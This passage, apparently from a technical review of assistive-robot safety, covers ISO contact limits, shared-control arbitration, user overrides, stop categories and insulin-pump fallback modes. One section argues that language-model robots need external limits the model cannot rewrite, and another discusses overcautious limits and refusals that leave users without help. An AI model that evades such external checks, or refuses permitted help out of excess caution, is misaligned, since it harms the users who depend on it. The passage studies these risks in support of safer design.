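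For stronger robots that may touch people, the standard gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO adopted these limits unchanged from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. They come largely from the Mainz study, in which researchers pressed on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. For an impact shorter than half a second, the permitted force is at least twice as high. The annex with these limits is advisory, but Hartmann and colleagues report that the main text now requires companies to measure the forces and pressures when their robots touch someone.

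A robot can't wait until it has hit someone to find out the force, so engineers convert the limit on force into a limit on speed. Zanella and colleagues show how. They treat the robot as a mass m_R hitting a part of the body with mass m_H, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. By then, it has absorbed an energy of

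½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v²

where v is the robot's speed before the impact. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose the force limit is 50 newtons, the stiffness is 20,000 newtons per metre, and the robot and the head are 4 kg each. The formula then gives a speed of 25 cm per second.

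The robot may move that fast partly because the head can move back when hit. If a headrest, which many wheelchair users have, keeps the head from recoiling, the term 1/m_H disappears and the limit falls to about 18 cm per second. Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter formula when something holds the body part in place, and point out that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't explicitly include this case in its speed constraints. Someone strapped into a chair also can't step back from the robot, as a standing worker usually can.

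The safe force and speed also depend on the shape of the object. Class I allows 50 newtons on a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres, a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. At that pressure, a fork that touches the lip with an area of 0.02 square centimetres may push with only 2 newtons. By the formula, the safe speed falls in the same proportion, from 25 cm per second to 1. Ferraro and colleagues also found that the new text gives two areas for the test, 0.5 and 1 square centimetres. They ask for clarification because the choice changes the pressure by a factor of two.

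Using pain as the limit is cautious for healthy people, because contact normally hurts before it injures. That is less certain for someone with fragile skin or brittle bones. A user who can't feel part of her body gets no warning from pain there and won't know to press stop. The Mainz figures are a sensible starting point for an assistive arm, but the arm still needs to be tested with the people who will use it.

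ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, is closer to the subject, but the edition in force, from 2014, is being replaced. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft of the replacement, covers physical contact between robots and people but not medical applications. ISO registered the draft for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026. An earlier version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for robots that carry people, which would leave out a smart wheelchair's main function. ISO is also drafting a standard for requirements that industrial and service robots share. Its January 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, excludes medical devices too. A feeding arm that counts as a medical device may therefore be formally outside the scope of all these documents.

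### Why a language model needs limits outside itself

A language model can turn almost any sentence into a plan, which makes it useful to someone whose needs don't fit a fixed list of actions. But nobody can test all of those plans in advance.

The designer can write limits into the model's instructions, such as "never move quickly near the user's face". The model will often follow them, but instructions only change how likely a plan is, and the motors will still accept the same commands. In the Chicago tests, a model without external joint limits planned a physically impossible half-turn of the wrist. Asking the model to check its own plan helps less than a separate check would, because a model that missed a problem when planning may well miss it again.

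Speed is another reason. The Chicago system needed more than 20 seconds to produce a plan, but an arm moving at 40 cm per second covers the 25 cm to the user's face in about 0.6 seconds. A filter that compares a measured distance with a limit can run many times in that time.

Another advantage of external limits is that they don't depend on why the software chose a command. One method is the virtual energy tank, a running budget of the energy that a controller may put into the robot's movement. Every push uses some of the budget, and when it runs out, the controller can't add any more energy. Zanella and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot controller learned by trial and error to do its task within such a budget. Because the budget sits outside the learned part, it can hold even during training, when the controller is still trying bad actions. The designer has to choose the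 amount carefully. A very large budget satisfies the mathematics but has no effect until it is nearly empty, and by then the arm may already have hit someone. How quickly the energy is released also matters, since even a small amount released very suddenly can produce a dangerous jerk.

A robot can stay within its physical limits and still carry out an unsuitable command. Suppose someone tells a household robot to take a woman's wheelchair to the garage while she is in bed. The robot could leave her stranded without breaking any limit on force, speed or distance. It could also bring a glass of water to a man whose doctor allows him only thickened drinks because he chokes on thin ones. Preventing this requires rules about tasks and people, such as "only she can have her wheelchair moved" or "no thin liquids". These rules should be in a program that the model can't rewrite, for the same reason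 as the speed limit.

An evaluator can test a language-model robot by giving it unsafe or unsuitable commands and counting how many it carries out. Even a good score doesn't replace the external rules. If a model refuses 99% of such commands, and a thousand households each give it one a week, it will carry out about ten a week. The score also depends on which commands the evaluator thought of. They might miss a request to bring a glass of water to a man who has trouble swallowing, because it looks unsuitable only to someone who knows about his condition.

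The evaluator should also count mistaken refusals. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by refusing to touch knives, hot drinks or medicine, yet be of little use to anyone who needs help with them.

### Where limits fail

An action can satisfy every limit and still be wrong. Suppose the arm brings a cup of nearly boiling tea to the user's lips at 5 cm per second, with hardly any force, and tilts it exactly as she asked. The scope allows this because temperature isn't part of the state. The designer can add a thermometer, and perhaps should, but no list of measurements will cover everything that can go wrong with a drink, such as an allergen or a cup that held cleaning fluid.

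A person who sees the steam can catch such errors, which is a reason to keep the user's confirmation and her ability to stop the arm even when the limits are good. But good limits may also make her less attentive. If the arm has never hurt her in two years, she may stop looking at what is in the cup.

A faulty sensor is harder for her to notice. Suppose the camera overestimates the distance to her face by 10 cm. When the gripper is 10 cm away, the camera reports 20 cm, and the rule with m = 5 cm permits 30 cm per second instead of 10. When the gripper touches her face, the camera still reports 10 cm, so the filter lets the arm keep pushing at 10 cm per second, even though its calculation is correct. If the image freezes at a reading of 25 cm, the limit stays at 40 cm per second however close the gripper gets.

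Designers can reduce this risk by subtracting the largest likely error from every measurement and by stopping the arm when a reading is too old. A 2 cm allowance, for example, would keep the gripper at least 7 cm away by the camera's measurement. They can also make the electronics more reliable. Ferraro and colleagues report that ISO 10218 now accepts safety functions for stronger robots if they have fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours. At that limit, a robot running continuously would have one such failure about every 258 years, and 10,000 of them would have roughly 39 a year. But a figure like this covers component failures, so it wouldn't include errors made with a working camera, such as misidentifying a white napkin as the user's chin.

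A limit that needs no sensor is more dependable here. A Class I robot can't push with more than 50 newtons even if the camera is wrong, because its motors aren't strong enough. This is presumably why ISO accepts less reliable safety functions in these robots than in stronger ones. But a weak arm can't do everything its user might want. It may be able to lift a fork but not a heavy saucepan, and it can't help the user out of a chair.

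The easiest way to avoid all these accidents is to make the limits very tight, but this can make the system useless. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot that stayed switched off would trivially satisfy the safety requirements. An arm restricted to 1 cm per second needs 80 seconds to bring a glass from 80 cm away, compared with about 3 seconds at 25 cm per second. Over a meal of forty mouthfuls, each carried the same distance, that adds up to about 53 minutes instead of 2.

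Tight limits often come from simplified calculations that nobody refined. Engineers sometimes assume that the person can never recoil, which in the earlier example cuts the allowed speed from 25 to 18 cm per second even for someone whose head is free to move. ISO/TS 15066 suggests estimating the robot's impact mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. Zanella and colleagues report that this estimate is often too cautious, which can make the robot needlessly slow. In some arm positions, though, the estimate is too low, which can let the robot move too fast.

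An injury from an assistive arm leads to a report and possibly a lawsuit, but nobody files a report when the arm stops short of the user's mouth. Designers may therefore make the limits tighter than the user would choose. Refusing to help the user doesn't make her safe, because she then goes without, waits for a caregiver, or asks someone to switch the safety filter off. Researchers testing an assistive arm should count the tasks its limits prevented as well as the injuries, and ask users whether they would have taken the risk.

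## Sharing control and taking it back during an action

A robotic arm can still move in many ways within its limits on force, speed and space, and the user and the software can choose different movements. If the user pushes the joystick left while the software steers right, the arbitration rule determines what the arm does.

### How a blend combines two commands

A common rule is a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat many existing kinds of assistance as versions of it:

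u = (1 − k) × user + k × machine

Here "user" is the movement she commands, "machine" is the movement the software would make towards the goal it has inferred, and k is the machine's share. At k = 0 she has full manual control, and at k = 1 her joystick does nothing.

Designers usually let k rise with the software's confidence that it has identified her goal. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) uses a simple measure of confidence, max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D = 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 when the glass is 30 cm away and 0.75 when it is 10 cm away.

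The designer also has to decide how strongly k responds to confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid rule, which never gave the machine full control, with an aggressive one, which gave it full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Eight students steered a robot arm towards one of two objects by moving their own bodies. In half the tasks, the software had the right goal from the start. In the other half, it wrongly predicted the nearer object until the student's movements indicated the other one.

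Tasks took about 30 seconds longer when the software started with the wrong goal. The aggressive rule made those tasks worse, but it was faster on hard tasks when the software was right. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive rule saves time overall only if the software is wrong in less than 16% of cases. That figure is rough because the study had eight participants, but it suggests that a fairly accurate system can still be too assertive.

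The best setting also depends on the person. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes an exploratory study in which people with and without spinal cord injuries told the researchers how to change the function that divided control.

Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, and no choice of k fully removes this risk. If she steers left round a vase and the software steers right round it, weighting them equally sends the arm straight into the vase.

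### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that blends the user's commands with its own must predict the user's goal before it can help, and the prediction may come late when several targets are close together. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested this kind of blending on a feeding task in which people steered a fork towards one of three bites. The software took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level required to assist, and it assisted for only 31% of the time.

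Their alternative keeps a probability for every possible goal and updates it with each push of the joystick. Suppose a red glass and a blue glass start out equally likely, and she gives a push that is three times as likely if she wants the blue one. The probability of blue rises to 75%, and a second such push raises it to 90%.

The software then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost, weighting each goal by its probability. If the red glass is ahead to the left and the blue one ahead to the right at the same angle, moving forward helps in both cases, so the arm can start at once. At 60% blue and 40% red, the sideways pulls mostly cancel out, and the arm drifts right at a fifth of the sideways speed it would have at 100% blue.

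Javdani and colleagues calculate the probabilities only from what the user does, not from where the arm has gone. Otherwise, if the software had moved the arm towards the red glass, it could treat that movement as evidence that she wanted that glass.

In a simpler grasping task, ten people with robotics experience worked faster with this method than with a blend, but felt less in control. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The method also assumes that the user keeps one goal throughout, so someone who changes her mind halfway has to outweigh the evidence from her earlier pushes.

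### Methods from 2026

Software can identify a user's goal with high confidence even when the robot cannot reach it. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) measures confidence about the goal and the robot's capability separately. One model uses the scene and the user's movements to estimate which of five instructions she is carrying out. A second model plans the robot's movement four times. If the four plans are similar and smooth, the software assigns a high capability score.

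The machine's share is then

k = σ[5(αβ − 0.4) − δ]

where α is the confidence about the goal, β is the capability score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The term δ measures disagreement. It is 0 when the two commands point the same way and 1 when they are opposite. If the software is certain of the goal but the capability score is only 0.2, the machine's share is about 27% when the commands agree. Without the capability score it would be 95%.

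Twelve people used a small robot arm to pick up and stack cubes and Lego pieces. They succeeded in 92% of trials with this rule, 83% with manual control, 44% when the share of control depended only on confidence about the goal, and 10% with fixed equal shares. The gap between the new rule and manual control is only four trials out of 48, and practice may explain part of it because everyone did the manual trials first. The much larger drop with the other two rules is better evidence that badly arbitrated help can be far worse than none. The capability score can also be misleading, because four plans can agree and all be wrong.

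Other recent systems use more signals. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) adds the user's gaze to the inputs that set the level of autonomy. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) combines brain, muscle and eye signals into a readiness score. This score has to persist before the software switches between holding still, assisting and carrying out the action.

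A designer can also avoid averaging by giving the user and the machine different parts of the task. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a prosthetic wrist by Vasile and colleagues. The software turns the wrist during the approach, while the user decides when to move to the next phase and makes the final grasp. The two commands can't cancel each other, but if the software turns the wrist the wrong way, the user needs another way to correct it.

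### Why a blend is not an override

Suppose the arm is moving towards the wrong glass with k = 0.7. The machine commands +1, which is full speed forward, and the user pulls the joystick all the way back, which is −1. The combined command is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (+1) = +0.4. If full speed is 25 cm per second, the arm still moves forward at 10 cm per second.

The disagreement term in the rule by Du and colleagues doesn't solve this. When both confidence scores are at their maximum, complete opposition from the user lowers the machine's share only from 95% to 88%. She can make the arm reverse only if αβ is below 0.6. Du and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce or drop the term once the robot's actions reliably match users' preferences. That might make ordinary use smoother, but it would further weaken her influence when the software is confident and wrong.

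In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) blend the user's commands with the software's. The user's share starts at 60% and falls as low as 20% when the software's confidence is high and the arm is near the goal. They describe the starting level as full user control, but the software has 40% of the command at that point.

| Rule | Result when the user commands −1 and the machine +1 |
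|---|---|
| Blend with k = 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Du and colleagues, both scores at maximum | +0.76 |
| Liu and colleagues, user's share at its lowest | +0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, user's share at its starting level | −0.2 |
| An opposing command stops the arm | 0 |
| An opposing command switches to manual control | −1 |

k doesn't stay at 0.7 when the user resists the robot. In the 2012 experiment, students whose robot headed for the wrong object quickly moved against it, which lowered the software's confidence and returned control to them. Regaining control takes time, though. If the software is 95% sure the user wants the red glass, and each opposing push is three times as likely from someone who wants the blue one, the odds in favour of red start at 19 to 1 and fall to about 6 to 1, then 2 to 1, then 0.7 to 1. The user has to keep pushing for three updates before blue becomes the likelier goal.

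It may not work at all if she wants neither glass. Software that can only choose between the red glass and the blue one has to treat her push as a sign that she wants one or the other, because it has no option for leaving her alone.

Dragan and Srinivasa also prove that, except in contrived cases, a blend can't leave the arm permanently stuck, because some input from the user will always move it. But this doesn't guarantee that she can move it away from her face.

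The last two rules in the table give the user priority. Stopping is usually the better response to a sudden push, since the push could mean that she wants the arm to go back or just to go no further. Switching to manual control sends the arm backwards at full speed, perhaps into something behind it, and leaves her to control every joint through a two-axis joystick. A gentler version removes only the part of the machine's command that she opposes, so the software keeps the glass upright while she pulls it away. The prosthetic-hand mode gives the user similar priority by letting a gesture reverse whatever the hand is doing.

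Priority rules must define when the user is opposing the machine. A tremor can push the joystick backwards several times a second, and a user who steers slightly to one side of the machine's path is correcting it rather than opposing it. The software could count a push as opposition only if it points more than 90 degrees away from the machine's direction and lasts at least 0.2 seconds. At 25 cm per second, the machine would travel 5 cm in that time.

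The designer also has to decide what happens when the user lets go of the stick. In the system by Liu and colleagues, letting go gives the robot full control, so that users can hand over once they see that the robot has the right goal. This is the reverse of hold-to-run, where releasing the control stops the machine. If she is used to hold-to-run, she might drop the stick in alarm and send the arm onwards. After an override, the machine's share of control should therefore stay at zero until she deliberately restores it. Otherwise, the arm would head for the same wrong glass again when she let go.

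### Stop, pause, override and veto

A user can override the machine by stopping, pausing or steering it. A stop ends the action, and the machine must be started again before it moves. A pause halts the movement but keeps the plan, so a user who is being fed can finish a sentence before the spoon continues. When the user steers, their movement replaces the machine's.

A veto rejects one option and leaves the others open. Suppose the software gives the red glass a probability of 60%, the blue glass 30% and a bottle 10%, and the user rejects the red glass. The software should set the red glass to zero and rescale the others to 75% and 25%. If it treats the veto as ordinary evidence instead, the red glass may become the most likely option again a few seconds later.

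A person with only one reliable signal can't have all of these. That signal is probably best used to stop the arm, because once the arm is still she can take her time choosing what to do next.

To use any of these commands, the user needs a way to signal while the machine is acting. It is hard for her to speak with a spoon in her mouth, and a joystick she is using to steer may not be free to signal a stop. Mitra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, built a scalp-signal interface that detects both the start and the end of an intended movement, so the same kind of signal can start and stop the assistance.

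The stop command also has to bypass the planning software, as it does in the Chicago system. If it went through arbitration, it would be weighted by 1 − k like her other inputs. A stop that acts between the planner and the motors, where the safety filter does, still works when the planner has frozen. The software that estimates her goal shouldn't be able to reinterpret the command either. Du and colleagues smooth their estimates over time, which cut mistaken switches of goal from 3.84% to 1.05% but can delay the response to a real change of mind. That delay is acceptable for the sake of steadier help, but not when she is trying to stop the system.

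### How far the arm travels before it stops

Even a stop that works perfectly takes time. The distance that the arm covers after something goes visibly wrong is

speed × (reaction time + system delay) + braking distance

Suppose a robotic arm is moving a cup toward a user's mouth at 25 cm per second. If she needs 0.5 seconds to react and the system needs 0.3 seconds to register her stop signal and pass it to the motors, the arm travels 25 × 0.8 = 20 cm before it begins to brake. If it then slows at 80 cm per second squared, the braking distance is speed² / (2 × 80), or about 4 cm. A cup 20 cm from her chin would reach her before the arm stopped.

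Halving the speed halves the distance covered during the delay and quarters the braking distance, so the total falls from 24 cm to 11 cm. The designer can also calculate a maximum speed from the space available. With 10 cm to spare and the same delays, the arm shouldn't exceed about 11 cm per second.

A slower trigger lets the arm travel much farther before it stops. At one setting, the brain implant that detects attempted grasps took a median of 1.23 seconds to respond, during which an arm moving at 25 cm per second would travel 31 cm. Better brakes would hardly shorten that distance, because nearly all of it comes from the delay.

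The user's total response time starts when she sees that something is wrong. If the arm moves towards both glasses for the first half of the movement, she can't react to a wrong choice until the paths to the two glasses separate.

### Users who cannot press, speak or push back

Some users cannot signal quickly. The woman who called her caregiver at night by attempting hand movements needed about a minute and a half for each call, which is too slow to stop a moving arm in time. Users can cancel the Chicago muscle stimulation by pushing against the machine, but someone whose arm is paralysed can't do this.

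One solution is to have the machine stop whenever the user stops signaling it to continue. For example, a robotic arm bringing her a drink might move only while she looks at the glass. She would have to watch the glass for the whole movement, and glancing at a visitor would interrupt her drink, but a false stop like this does little harm.

Another option is to have the arm stop by itself at points where an error would become visible. It could pick up a glass, hold it where she can see it, and wait for her signal before coming closer. This requires one signal per drink, and because she can take as long as she needs to give it, a signal that is too slow to stop the arm can still work well as an approval.

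A caregiver can hold a stop button for her, but the caregiver also needs time to react and may be looking elsewhere. A user in this position gets most of her control from decisions she makes before the arm moves, such as how close it may come and where it must wait. If she has no usable stop, the manufacturer shouldn't claim that she can override the machine.

### Brain signals that follow a perceived error

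Researchers have long hoped to get a stop signal from the user without requiring her to act. When a person notices a mistake, the brain involuntarily produces a characteristic electrical pattern called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect.

Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) describes a project, led by the engineer Hemanth Manjunatha, in which the operator of a remotely controlled robot wears an electrode cap. When the software detects an error signal, the robot can slow down, stop or return control to the operator. Manjunatha says the brain reacts to an error faster than the person can move a hand to correct it. To avoid hours of calibration, his team trains a general model of brain signals and then adjusts it to each person.

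The project also uses Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for writing rules about how measurements may change over time. Such rules might require the arm to slow below 5 cm per second within 0.2 seconds of an error signal, and to keep its gripper closed while holding a cup above someone's lap. Expansión, a Mexican business magazine, reports that these rules are meant to keep a misread brain signal from causing an even riskier reaction. The rules can limit what the robot does after a false alarm, but they can't be used to detect that the alarm was false.

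The university presents the detection and the robot's response as existing work, done with simulation software and physical hardware. It gives no success rate, false-alarm rate or number of participants. It mainly names nuclear sites and deep-sea inspections as settings, and mentions prosthetic limbs and exoskeletons only as future applications.

*Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes an experiment in which a detected error signal corrected a robot's choice of object while the person watched. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) extended live detection to people with spinal cord injuries. Much of the work is further from daily use. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), for example, used earlier recordings from twelve people to train a simulated arm. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) observe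 in *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* that most studies of brain-controlled robots stay in simulation.

False alarms are the main obstacle. *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* tested whether software could recognise the error signals of people it hadn't been trained on. The software scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector at that level might catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 30% of correct movements. If an arm makes 200 movements a day and 10 are wrong, that detector would catch 7 errors and raise 57 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

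Given these numbers, slowing the arm makes more sense than stopping it. A false alarm then delays the movement by a second or two, and a true one leaves the user more time to stop the arm deliberately. Slowing also suits an involuntary signal. The user can't choose to withhold it, and she might notice a small error without wanting the arm to respond, so it would be wrong to treat every error signal as her command.

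The signal also can't arrive before she notices the mistake, though it could shorten her reaction time after that. In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), a robot named an object and then pointed at one, and the person watching couldn't be sure it had chosen correctly until it pointed. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) lists the resulting delay as a limitation of the approach.

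### Whether the user notices in time

A user who can always stop an assistive machine is in control only if she notices errors in time. Several experiments give reasons to doubt that she will.

Some students in the 2012 study followed the robot's movement without realising that they were no longer in control. The software had inferred their intention correctly, so this caused no harm, but a person who thinks she is steering has no reason to supervise the software.

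Liu and colleagues tested whether people can tell what goal a machine has inferred. Twenty participants steered a dot on a screen towards one of two objects that were close together, with help from software that took the efficient path. When the researchers paused the task halfway, participants who had been watching closely named the software's inferred goal correctly in 54% of trials. Guessing would have given about 50%.

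Misplaced trust causes a different problem. In the Chicago experiment, four people mistook meaningless muscle movements for purposeful ones. Handing over decisions may also reduce awareness. Javdani and colleagues cite work by Gombolay and others in which people were less aware of the situation when the machine assigned the goals.

Designers can best respond to these findings by making errors easier to see. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of their software that veers the dot early towards one object, choosing movements that would make little sense for any other goal. Participants then named the inferred goal correctly in 96% to 99% of trials. With a real robot arm, fifteen people used 27% less joystick effort, though the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

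This is a large improvement in what people can see, but it doesn't show that they would stop a wrong movement. Liu and colleagues didn't test cases where the software was confident but mistaken, and they warn that a strong, clear movement towards the wrong goal could be harder to resist. The lower effort could also work against the user, because people let go earlier when they trust the movement sooner, which gives the robot full control.

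Dragan and Srinivasa are more optimistic, arguing that users easily detect and correct a robot that confidently moves in the wrong direction. The students in their study did correct it quickly, but they were concentrating on tasks that averaged about half a minute, and each had just been told which object to fetch.

Conditions are less favourable in daily use. If the software is right 99% of the time and she makes 40 requests a day, the arm reaches for the wrong thing about once every two and a half days. She would have to watch about a hundred movements to catch one error, often while eating or talking. These experiments used short trials, so they can't show how well anyone keeps watching for errors after six months.

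Researchers could test whether a user can stop a robotic arm's mistake in time. With her prior consent, they could have an arm she has used for months occasionally move towards the wrong glass, at a safe distance from her, and record how far it travels before she stops it. If it usually travels further than the distance between the glass and her face, the arm should move more slowly or wait for her approval before coming close to her.

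## Reaching a safe state and undoing effects

Even a stop that works in time can leave the arm in a hazardous position, such as with a fork in the user's mouth or a full cup above her keyboard. The machine then needs a rule for what to do next, and someone may have to clean up.

### Four meanings of "reversible"

People who call an assistive action reversible may mean any of four things:

- the user can withdraw permission, so that the system no longer has the right to act;
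- she can interrupt the action, so that the movement ends;
- the system can revert to a safe state or to manual control;
- someone can undo the action's effects on the world.

A user can withdraw permission without interrupting the action, or interrupt it without bringing the system to a safe state. Even a system that reaches a safe state may not have undone its effects. If a feeding robot checks for permission only before each bite, and the user ends the meal while a spoon is on its way, the spoon still arrives. If she stops a robotic hoist halfway between the bed and the wheelchair, she is left hanging in a sling, and the hoist can't reach a safe state unless someone can lower it by hand. If a robotic arm tips soup over her laptop, it can return to its rest position and give her back the joystick, but the laptop will still be ruined. Similarly, stopping a software agent may not cancel a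 payment instruction it has already sent, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), writing about industrial robots in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard. A safe action can still be unauthorised. If the user of a feeding robot ends the meal because she doesn't want any more, finishing the bite may be safe, but the robot would be feeding her against her will. If the camera fails, the robot can no longer deliver the bite safely, even though she may still want it.

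Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a robot by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. For a feeding arm, a tester would press stop with the spoon in the bowl, halfway up, at the lips and in the mouth. The right exit probably differs for each position.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Cutting the power seems the most dependable way to stop a machine because it works even if the software has crashed, but gravity and momentum can still move the machine once its motors are off. The machine can instead stop and hold its position under power, retreat, or finish the movement.

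| Situation | Freeze | Go limp | Retreat | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork in the mouth | The prongs stay between her teeth | The arm's weight presses on her jaw | The fork comes out, unless she has bitten down on it | The fork goes further in |
| Exoskeleton in mid-stride | Her momentum tips her over the locked legs | The supporting knee buckles | The foot moves back while her weight moves forward | Both feet reach the ground |
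| Powered hand holding a hot drink | The cup stays upright, but she can't let go of it | The cup falls | The hand can't do this without the arm | She puts the cup down and the hand opens |
| Wheelchair on a slope | The chair stays where it is | The chair rolls downhill | The chair backs uphill and may tip | The chair reaches level ground |

If a feeding robot has to stop while the fork is in the user's mouth, retreating is usually best. The arm should go back along the path it came in by, with a low force limit so that the fork doesn't drag on clenched teeth. If the user has bitten down, the arm should support its own weight and let her head move it. Both responses take power. Freezing is tolerable if the user can pull her head back, but a headrest may prevent that.

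If the user presses stop in mid-stride, an exoskeleton should usually finish the step, or a shorter version of it, and then stand still with the knees locked. This looks as if the stop command has failed, so any movement after the command needs a strict limit. If the user pressed stop because the foot was about to land on a cat, the exoskeleton needs to put the foot down before it reaches the cat.

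How a powered hand behaves without power depends on its mechanism. Many prosthetic hands keep their grip because the fingers can't drive the gears backwards. A grip produced by muscle stimulation ends when the current stops. "EMS stop" would therefore make someone with a paralysed hand drop the cup, while the Chicago participants could have held on by themselves. The secure-grip check in the hybrid prosthetic hand doesn't help here, because it applies only to release gestures.

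Powered wheelchairs usually have brakes that a spring applies and an electric current holds open, so a power failure stops the chair. Stopping that suddenly on a downhill slope can throw the user forward, so the best response is to slow down smoothly under power and then apply the brake. If a caregiver has disengaged the motors to push the chair by hand, the brakes may not hold it. Ignoring friction, a chair that starts rolling freely down a ramp that drops 1 metre in 12 travels nearly 4 metres in three seconds and reaches 2.4 metres per second.

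A remotely operated robot also needs a plan for losing its connection. Mint's *All alone with a robot*, an opinion column, describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing. It collapsed on its back with its limbs still moving. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off, which an older person alone at home couldn't do.

### Stop categories in machine standards

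The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describe three categories:

- a category 0 stop removes the power immediately, so the control system has no part in how the machine comes to rest;
- a category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down, then removes it;
- a category 2 stop also slows the machine under power, but leaves the power on afterwards.

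Universal Robots says its robot arms stay on their planned path during a category 2 stop. That is useful near a face, because the user has some idea of where the arm will go.

A category 2 stop freezes the machine in place. A category 0 stop may let it go limp or may lock it, depending on its brakes. None of the three stop categories moves the machine to a safer position first, which is necessary when it is holding a fork in someone's mouth.

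According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function in every mode. Both categories leave the motors without power, so a feeding arm can't retreat after an emergency stop. The arm therefore needs an ordinary stop that would withdraw the fork under power, and a separate emergency stop that would cut the power when the software or the motors malfunction. A user who can give only one signal could press once for the ordinary stop and again for the emergency stop.

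The categories come from workplaces where people can keep away from the machine. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* warns users to stay out of a machine's zone of operation while it coasts to a stop. Someone using a feeding arm or an exoskeleton is always in that zone, so a stop that is acceptable in a factory may be unacceptable for that person.

### Fallback modes in medical devices

Some medical devices can't just stop, because the patient needs them to keep working. IEC 60601-1-10 (2020) sets requirements for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers, which measure something about the patient's body and adjust their output to control it. The standard applies to many types of controller, from simple linear ones to neural networks. iTeh Standards' *EN 60601-1-10* (2021), a summary of the European version, gives blood glucose and body temperature as examples of what these controllers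 regulate.

When such a controller can no longer work, for instance because a sensor has failed, the device needs a fallback mode that doesn't depend on the automatic adjustment. An infusion pump might switch to a fixed rate, or sound an alarm and hand over to a nurse. The first edition, IEC (2007), already had sections on alarms and on logging the variables that the controller uses. Both matter for reversion, because someone has to know that the device has handed over control and be able to find out why.

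The stop categories are meant to bring a machine to rest, whereas a fallback mode keeps providing some of the help. Most robot arms don't regulate a variable in the body, so this standard wouldn't normally cover them. But an exoskeleton is more like an infusion pump than a factory press, because its wearer still needs physical support if its balance software fails.

### When an insulin pump hands back control

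Automated insulin delivery gives the best data on how reversion works in daily life. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin day and night, and too much or too little can be dangerous. A sensor measures glucose under the skin, and software adjusts an insulin pump. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that most of these systems are "hybrid" because the user still has to program the insulin for meals. The first commercial hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, came out in 2016. Its successor, the 780G, has a manual mode and an automatic mode that adjusts the background insulin every five minutes, according to *Sex Differences in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics and Glucose Variability*.

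The 670G insulin pump leaves automatic mode in stages. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* reports that the pump can deliver its maximum automatic rate for up to four hours or its minimum for up to two and a half. It then switches to a cautious background rate, called safe basal, for another hour and a half before leaving automatic mode. This gives the user time to deal with the cause while still receiving insulin.

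That study compared two insulins and counted 1,194 exits from automatic mode. Users caused 15% of them by switching off the automation or suspending the pump. Delivery limits caused another 28%, and high glucose (above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 mg/dL for three hours) caused 30%. The rest had no identified reason. The automatic mode of the 780G, by comparison, aims for 100 to 120 mg/dL, so the 670G often handed back control when the user's glucose was already far too high. This may be justified, because a blocked tube can cause persistent high glucose and software can't unblock it. But the user has to take over at a bad moment and may be asleep.

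Exits from automatic mode are fairly rare in later systems. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* found 1.2 exits a week per person in a trial, about a quarter of them overnight. The most common reasons were that the user had turned the automation off or had not calibrated the sensor, each about 0.3 times a week. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports 0.9 exits a week per person among 4,120 users, who started slightly more than half of the exits themselves and spent 94% of their time in automatic mode.

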